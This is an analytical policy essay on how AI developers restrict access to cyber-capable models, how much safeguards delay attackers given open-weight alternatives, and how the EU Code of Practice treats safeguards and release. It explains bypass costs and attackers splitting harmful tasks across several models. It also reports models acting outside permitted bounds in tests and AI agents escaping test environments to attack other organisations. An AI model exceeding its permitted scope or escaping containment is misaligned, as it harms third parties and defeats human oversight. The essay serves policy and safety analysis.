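Anthropic can make a key expire, but other controls depend on partners' own statements. It asks organisations in the higher tiers to attest that they run background checks and control which outside networks their machines can reach. A careless partner could attest to this in good faith and be wrong.

A malicious applicant who passes vetting gets access without having to steal anything. Identity checks show who applicants are, and certificates and published research show what they can do, but a skilled criminal may have a real passport and good qualifications. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. The developer would then approve one malicious applicant and turn away 999 honest ones. Stricter checks might stop the last malicious applicant, but they would probably also turn away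 many more honest ones.

Vetting makes misuse riskier for the attacker. Police can trace a verified account to a person more easily than an anonymous one, and someone who loses access can't register again with just a new email address. Monitoring can also reveal intent that the application didn't. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. These can catch someone who attacks a system outside the agreed scope, but probably work less well when a user lies about the scope.

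Fast checks make vetted access bearable for honest users. AppSec Santa (2026) includes a researcher's account of Claude blocking their work in the morning and Anthropic approving their application that afternoon. But a criminal who convincingly used someone else's identity would also get access quickly.

The verification process can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been rejected. Either way, honest users lost access because of the fault.

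Even when a vetted user gives a clear instruction, the model may attack something else. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber acted outside the permitted bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, a team that ran 10,000 similar tasks would still see about seven such cases.

### Who gets access first

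Restricted release gives AI companies a lot of influence over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes these companies as a new power centre that helps decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing's launch partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller competitor without access would have to find flaws with weaker models while access is restricted.

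*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the first version of Glasswing as access for a few major technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access in the June expansion.

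An organisation's country can count against it when it seeks access for defensive work, even if its own record is good. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment among its criteria, along with the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or force an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These are reasonable security criteria, but hospitals in excluded countries run much of the same software as hospitals in the United States.

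Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of either programme, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, questioned OpenAI's claim to "democratize" access because the best tools required a further application after the identity check.

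Anthropic replies that its partners protect far more people than they employ. If a company fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a small business that runs the system gets the patch without using Mythos. When places are limited, it makes sense to start with the software that the most people depend on. Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually. By that estimate, the 200 or so members in June were at most about 0.1% of those who will need them.

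Access has widened since then. Individuals can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. It costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

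The argument about shared software is strong for operating systems and browsers, but it doesn't cover flaws in a defender's own setup. A town's water company may have a badly configured network or control software that nobody else uses, and no large partner will look for flaws there. Credits also don't pay for someone to review the flaws a model reports. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may receive dozens of machine-generated reports and have one free evening a week to deal with them.

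## How other available models limit one developer's safeguards

A criminal who fails Anthropic's identity check can try another company's model, or download one that nobody monitors. Even a perfect safeguard therefore denies the criminal only the help that other available models can't provide. The model's advantage over those alternatives varies by task and shrinks as competitors catch up.

### The cheapest model that can do the job

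FAR.AI makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others before giving up, getting caught or finding one that breaks. Suppose that a task requires capability c, and that model i has capability cᵢ and costs bᵢ to bypass. The attacker's cost is then

min bᵢ, over all models with cᵢ ≥ c

An attacker pays for the cheapest bypass among the models that can do the task. FAR.AI put the price of a bypass at $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. If both models can do the task, Anthropic could make Fable 5 a hundred times more expensive to break and the attacker would still pay $58. If only Fable 5 can do it, the attacker pays the whole increase. With an open-weight model, a bypass costs close to nothing and the attacker pays mainly for hardware.

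FAR.AI considers the gap fixable, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. It suggests governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems. That would make the weakest hosted models harder to break, but it would do little about downloaded ones.

### When a weaker model isn't enough

The formula treats capability as a single number, but a model can match its rivals at one task and fall far behind them at another. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and published a comparison with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted users. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the results, which nobody had independently verified.

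| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, bypassing a closed model's safeguards gains an attacker little if they only want to find flaws, but still a lot if they want working attacks. Extra time didn't help GLM-5.3 catch up, since it completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar distinction in a June interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He denied that Mythos was an "unbeatable cyber God" but said it did really well at writing working exploits.

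The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows why it matters whether a weaker model always fails or sometimes succeeds. According to NIST, the model never achieved full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the model has some chance of success. Kimi K3 did complete an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can start again has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. That rate is very rough because it rests on a single success, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failed runs.

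Low prices make repeated attempts more practical. In tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of network-attack tasks and OpenAI's best restricted cyber model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model. An attacker could make about 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol.

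An attacker may not need a bypass either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks, where the requests were not openly malicious.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

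This method favors open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026. Lee and Barry (2026) give a newer figure for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table also includes an older estimate from *Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch AI's work on the subject.

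| Published | Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
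| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's earlier tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its measure the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI uses different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. But AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's mid-August announcement was January or February, before either of those models came out.

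The range of 4 to 7 months also leaves out AISI's worst result for an open model. On a simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was new. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

Most of the known errors in these estimates make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. It also says that private tests may exaggerate the gap if they run open models through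 hosting companies that serve degraded versions.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

### What a few months are worth

If a closed model's safeguards hold for a time T, and an equally capable open model appears after a lag L, the safeguards delay attackers by whichever is shorter:

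delay = min(T, L)

If a comparable open model appears six months after a closed one, safeguards on the closed model that hold for three years delay attackers no longer than safeguards that hold for six months. A developer that already expects its safeguards to outlast that gap would do more good by helping defenders use the time than by strengthening the safeguards further. Once the open model is available, the safeguards still matter for anything the open model does badly, and each new closed model starts another period of delay.

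In AISI's December test, Help Net Security reports, GPT-6 Astra broke into the hardened network at a median cost of $429 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if open-weight models lagged by six or seven months on this task, an equally capable one would arrive around March or April 2027. AISI lists several reasons why the test was easier than a real attack, including a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

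Open models also make slow updates more dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw early therefore helps defenders less if the fix is public for weeks before users receive it. Shipping updates faster, or keeping the code private until they ship, would help even if no AI developer changed its release strategy.

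At first, the cost of hardware limits who can run a new open model without a hosting company. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics processor matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier. After that lag, an attacker no longer needs a hosting company to run a model as capable as the original.

These calculations apply to software, where defenders can repair flaws while they wait. AISI cautions that its results don't carry over to other capabilities, so biological safeguards may not have the same four to seven months, and months may not be enough to prepare.

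### Distillation

A developer can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for those of busy customers. The evidence came from Anthropic's own account records, so outsiders can't easily check the totals or how much the other models improved.

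The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly at developing exploits. This is plausible, since a model can't learn from answers that a classifier blocked. But exploit development also takes prolonged trial and error, which might be hard to learn from another model's finished answers even without a classifier. So the weak score is compatible with distillation but isn't good evidence of it.

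Z.ai, which wasn't among the three companies, attributes GLM-5.3's cyber skills to longer and more varied practice tasks and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. GLM-5.3 uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2. If Z.ai's account is right, better protection against distillation would have done little to slow GLM-5.3's progress.

### Several models on one job

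An attacker can also misuse a well-protected model without bypassing its safeguards. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, divided harmful tasks between two models. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult parts that looked harmless, and a weaker model with few safeguards did the easy but harmful parts. In some experiments, a person chose how to divide the task. In others, the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong one and then used the answers to complete the original task.

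The combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model did alone, without the strong model ever having to give a harmful answer.

An attacker can use a different model for each step of an attack, which can reduce the need to bypass safeguards. Suppose an attack has ten steps. Nine look harmless, so the strongest available model will do them. The tenth is openly harmful but easy, so a weak open-weight model can do it. The attacker needs no bypass, even if the strong model's safeguards are perfect. Those safeguards prevent the attack only if some step is both too hard for the weak model and recognisably harmful.

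Open-weight models have improved so much since 2024 that an attacker now needs a closed model for fewer steps of an attack. Security companies also combine models for defensive work. CNA reports that in June 2026 the Chinese firm 360 claimed its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, had matched Mythos at finding flaws. Nobody has verified the claim, but if it is roughly right, testing models one at a time would underestimate what people can do with them.

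Developers could share information about suspicious accounts to detect some of these divided projects. They would still miss any steps the attacker ran on a private computer, which are likely to include the incriminating one.

### Judging a release by what it adds

If attackers can already get most of what a model offers, it seems unfair to blame its developer for all the harm it could do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already allows. Their framework has six steps:

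1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research and found that many studies hadn't provided enough evidence to judge the marginal risk. The GAO's covert test, described earlier, would also lack the evidence needed at the fourth step because it had no comparison group. Similar reasoning underlies the capability-gain axis on the two severity scales for bypasses. It also underlies an exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, which frees a developer from the Code's security duties if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

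The main objection, which Wallace and colleagues raised when they tested gpt-oss, is that the baseline rises with each release, so many small additions can amount to a large one. Open models' scores on ExploitBench rose quickly in the summer of 2026. In NIST's comparison, GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24%, and Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32%. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though it ran its own test, so that figure may not be strictly comparable. Someone judging Kimi K3 only by what it added to GLM-5.2 would have seen an increase of eight percentage points, while the best reported score more than doubled over the summer.

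Simultaneous releases create another problem. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and plan to publish them in the same week. Each can truthfully argue that its release adds almost nothing, because the other model will be available anyway. Both releases pass a test of added risk, even though together they give attackers something no open model offered before. A regulator would have to assess the two releases together to notice this.

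Supporters of the framework can reply that defences also improve. When models improve in many small steps, software companies have time to find and repair flaws, so the total risk may grow more slowly than the models' abilities. The framework allows for this because it covers both existing defences and how easily society could add new ones. The argument is strongest when defenders use each new model promptly, and much weaker when repairs take years.

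One argument for open release is that holding back one model achieves nothing if other developers publish theirs. This argument is strong when a company is deciding alone and the others would publish anyway. But the company's decision may partly influence theirs, because an open release gives competitors a model to build on and makes it easier for them to say that their own releases add little risk.

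A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop the baseline from drifting. But once a model above the limit is public, blocking an equally dangerous one may add little safety and would still deprive users of its benefits. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered both marginal risk, which better measures what one decision changes, and absolute risk, which better measures how much danger the public faces.

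### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* names Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face among the signatories, and sums up the argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is that criminals will get open models anyway, so everyone else should have them for defence.

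Anthropic didn't sign. It expressed support for "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten calls this position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, later said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

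Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that all advanced models have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. This is a reasonable answer for a business that wants to run an open model securely, but it doesn't address an attacker who prefers a model without safeguards. Businesses also have a strong financial incentive to use open models. Revolut, a European online bank, said it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

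Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. It also delayed the weights' release by about two weeks for security checks and promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. If the published weights contain the same abilities, that limit will work only on Z.ai's own service.

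The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are a greater danger than open models because they would harm innovation and liberty. It also argues that neither open nor closed technology is inherently better. That may be true of software in general, but it doesn't address the concern that nobody can withdraw published weights after discovering a dangerous ability.

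Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but doubts that "fine" was the right word and admits "I'm nervous about it". He points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox flaws, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

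A likely capability gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos weakens Lambert's comparison, and he doesn't discuss it. By Lee and Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 was probably closer to the closed models of early 2026 than to Mythos Preview, and in Z.ai's own tests it was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks. A quiet month after its release is therefore only weak evidence about the effects an open-weight Mythos would have had. Black October isn't strong evidence for the opposite view either, since many of the disclosures may have come from defenders using AI to find and fix flaws.

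Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, discusses in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* how governments will train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further to make powerful cyber weapons, and why AI has so far favoured defenders. A state with its own specialists and training data can improve an open model well beyond its published scores, so the measured lag of open models may be a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do.

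Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, states the critics' view most bluntly. One heading in *AI #179 Part 2* reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He was writing partly about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Some supporters of open models feared that a regulator could later change the bill's thresholds to cover those models. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides. A US law would also have limited reach, since the leading open-weight models come from China and Americans can download them from sites abroad.

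## What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based in China or the United States. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't explain in detail how to do these things.

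The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with Article 55 either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork than other methods require. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. But Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the chapter that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

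### The clauses on safeguards and release

Under Measure 5.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They must take into account how they release and distribute the model, so a safeguard that is good enough for a hosted model can be inadequate if the same model is available for download.

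The chapter lets developers count a cautious release as a safety mitigation, but it also requires them to consider a wide release as a possible source of systemic risk. The examples of mitigations in Measure 5.1 include limiting API access to vetted users and initially withholding the weights, along with data filtering, refusal training and classifiers. Appendix 1.3.3 lists release and distribution strategies, the number of users, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

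Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards under attack. The more the case for release depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. Light testing of refusals may be enough for a model that couldn't help with a serious attack even without safeguards, but a developer must test a classifier very hard if it is all that keeps the public from getting competent help with a pathogen. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. After Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, a developer would struggle to argue that testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks is state of the art.

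Under Appendix 3.2, testers also have to bring out what the model can do at least as skillfully as the people likely to misuse it, for example by fine-tuning it. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter's suggested minimum for most tests is 20 business days.

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 turn the results into a decision:

1. The developer defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
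2. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin, which here means an allowance for error.
4. It goes ahead only if the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers bypass or switch off. The chapter gives no formula for the size of the margin.

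The developer sets the tiers, makes the decision, and explains both in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval first. A developer acting in good faith may instead send a shorter interim report by that date and the full one up to 15 business days later. If the AI Office then finds a serious mistake in the full report, the developer can still restrict access to a hosted model, but if the weights were released openly, thousands of people may already have them by then.

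### One imagined model, released twice

The chapter has no worked example of a model moving from an API to open weights, so this one is an interpretation. Suppose a signatory launches a model through an API in January and plans to publish the weights in July. The signatory has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, checks accounts and bans people who misuse the service.

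| Safeguard | Through the API | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Counts | Counts as far as tests show that attackers can't cheaply restore the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Counts as far as it survives jailbreak tests | Counts for very little, because fine-tuning removes it |
| Classifiers | Count | Count only on services that choose to run them |
| Account checks and bans | Count | Don't apply to downloaded copies |
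| Holding back the weights | Counts | No longer exists |

July's release probably needs a new assessment, even though the weights are the same as in January. Measure 7.6 calls for a new Model Report when a model's affordances (roughly, what its configuration and surroundings make possible) change materially. Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies under the heading of affordances and other sources of risk. The glossary also treats copies with different safeguards as different versions of a model.

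It is less certain whether the developer must finish the new assessment before release. It must if "a deliberate change to a model" triggers the assessment, but publishing unchanged weights isn't obviously such a change. Still, Measure 4.2 allows a developer to make a model available only if the risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for open weights after publishing them.

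The exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models probably wouldn't apply either. The downloadable version would match the hosted one on every benchmark, but the exemption also requires that no known difference in safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the missing classifiers are such a difference.

The developer could reuse January's results where they still hold, such as scores on general ability. It would have to test again how dangerous the model becomes after someone removes its refusals and fine-tunes it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would also have to try to restore the biology knowledge that filtering removed.

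The same test result can justify releasing a model through an API but not publishing its weights. Suppose the developer's limit is a score of 60 on a test of dangerous skills, and the maliciously fine-tuned model scores 52. The developer adds 4 points for abilities its testers may have missed, and expects better tools and training methods to add 2 more every six months. For the API, it only has to allow for the six months until its next report, so its estimate is 58. Published weights stay in use for years, so their estimate reaches 60 after one year and passes it soon afterwards.

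The Model Report for July would have to explain why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It would also have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. A large gap can be reassuring for a hosted model because it shows how much the safeguards reduce the risk. But if the weights are open, the developer should assume that the two risks are nearly equal, since an attacker can remove the safeguards and bring out the same abilities.

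In January's report, the developer could promise to suspend access if an unpatched universal jailbreak appeared. In July's report, it has no comparable response, although the monitoring the chapter suggests, such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, could at least reveal misuse.

### How one company's release relaxes another's duties

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This applies even if a developer already plans to publish the weights. Protecting them after publication has little point because anyone can download them.

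A second exemption covers any model less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. The argument is that a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption therefore depends on what other companies release. If company B publishes the weights of a better model than the one company A hosts, A's duties under Commitment 6 end for its hosted model, even if B never signed the Code or tested its own model for dangerous abilities. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a leading hosted model could become exempt within a year of its release, though A's newest model would usually still be covered.

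The clause does not specify how to compare capabilities. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beats Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. If a better score on one benchmark were enough, Anthropic could claim the exemption for Mythos 5. It makes more sense to require the open model to be better at every relevant dangerous task. The chapter supports this reading, since signatories are asked to interpret it in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

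Besides theft, the Code's security measures cover insiders who tamper with a model or its training data. An older model may be worthless to a thief but still answer millions of customers a day, which makes it a good target for sabotage. If the Code's measures no longer apply to such a model, Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, but the developer has no specific list to follow.

The exemption doesn't affect safety mitigations. Company A would still have to keep its classifiers robust under Measure 5.1, although it could argue that they prevent less harm now that a better model is free.

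### Open-source models and people who modify them

The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from part of its documentation requirements, but under Article 53(2) this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of a frontier open-weight model therefore has the same duties under Article 55 as a company that hosts its own model, even though the open-weight developer has fewer safeguards to rely on.

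Under EU law, someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would take a processor that performs 10^15 operations per second over 900,000 hours, or about a century.

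Removing a model's refusals can take only minutes, so the people who do it fall far below the threshold, though other laws may apply to what they do with the modified model. Only the original developer therefore has to plan for fine-tuning attacks, and it must do so before publishing the weights.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta hadn't signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

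DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai aren't on the list of signatories either. These companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the Code's commitments on attack testing don't cover the models with the weakest safeguards. The Act still applies to these companies if they put a qualifying model on the EU market, but the AI Office has to judge them directly against Article 55, without detailed commitments to check.

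### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests of a model, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The percentage is the larger amount for companies with turnover above €500 million.

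The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

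Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed reports, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company that takes a month to notice an attack could therefore still meet the deadline if it reports within five days of noticing.

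Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information. The Act may not cover these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

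Even if the Commission wins that argument, the case wouldn't settle how robust a safeguard has to be against hostile users, because the agents in these incidents broke out of tests without any outsider defeating a safeguard.

### Criticisms and replies

A weakness of Measure 5.1 is that it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "sufficiently". Developers must define measurable tiers of model capability, but they don't have to define a measurable level of resistance to attack. An expert might break one developer's safeguards in minutes and another's in hours, and both developers could call their safeguards sufficient.

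The best reply is that no single number would work, because AISI's and FAR.AI's results for a single model varied widely with the type of harm and with how the testers calculated the cost. The right number also depends on how dangerous the model is and how widely available it is. Developers would also train their models to pass whatever test the number came from.

These are good reasons to keep a fixed number out of the Code, but the AI Office could still ask every developer to report the same basic facts, such as the testers' hours and budget, the kinds of attack they tried, and the result for each type of harm. It could then compare Model Reports. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting asked the AI Office to issue guidance continually and suggested reviewing the text about every two years.

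Like the EU Code, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not set a level of robustness that mitigations must meet. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their mitigations and how they review them before deployment.

Critics also object that developers largely assess themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Code does normally require signatories to use independent outside evaluators before release. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of such evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

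They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing in good faith, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This would help independent researchers, who now risk losing their accounts, but it protects only evaluators who meet the developer's published criteria. A developer that searches for qualified evaluators before release and finds none may go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

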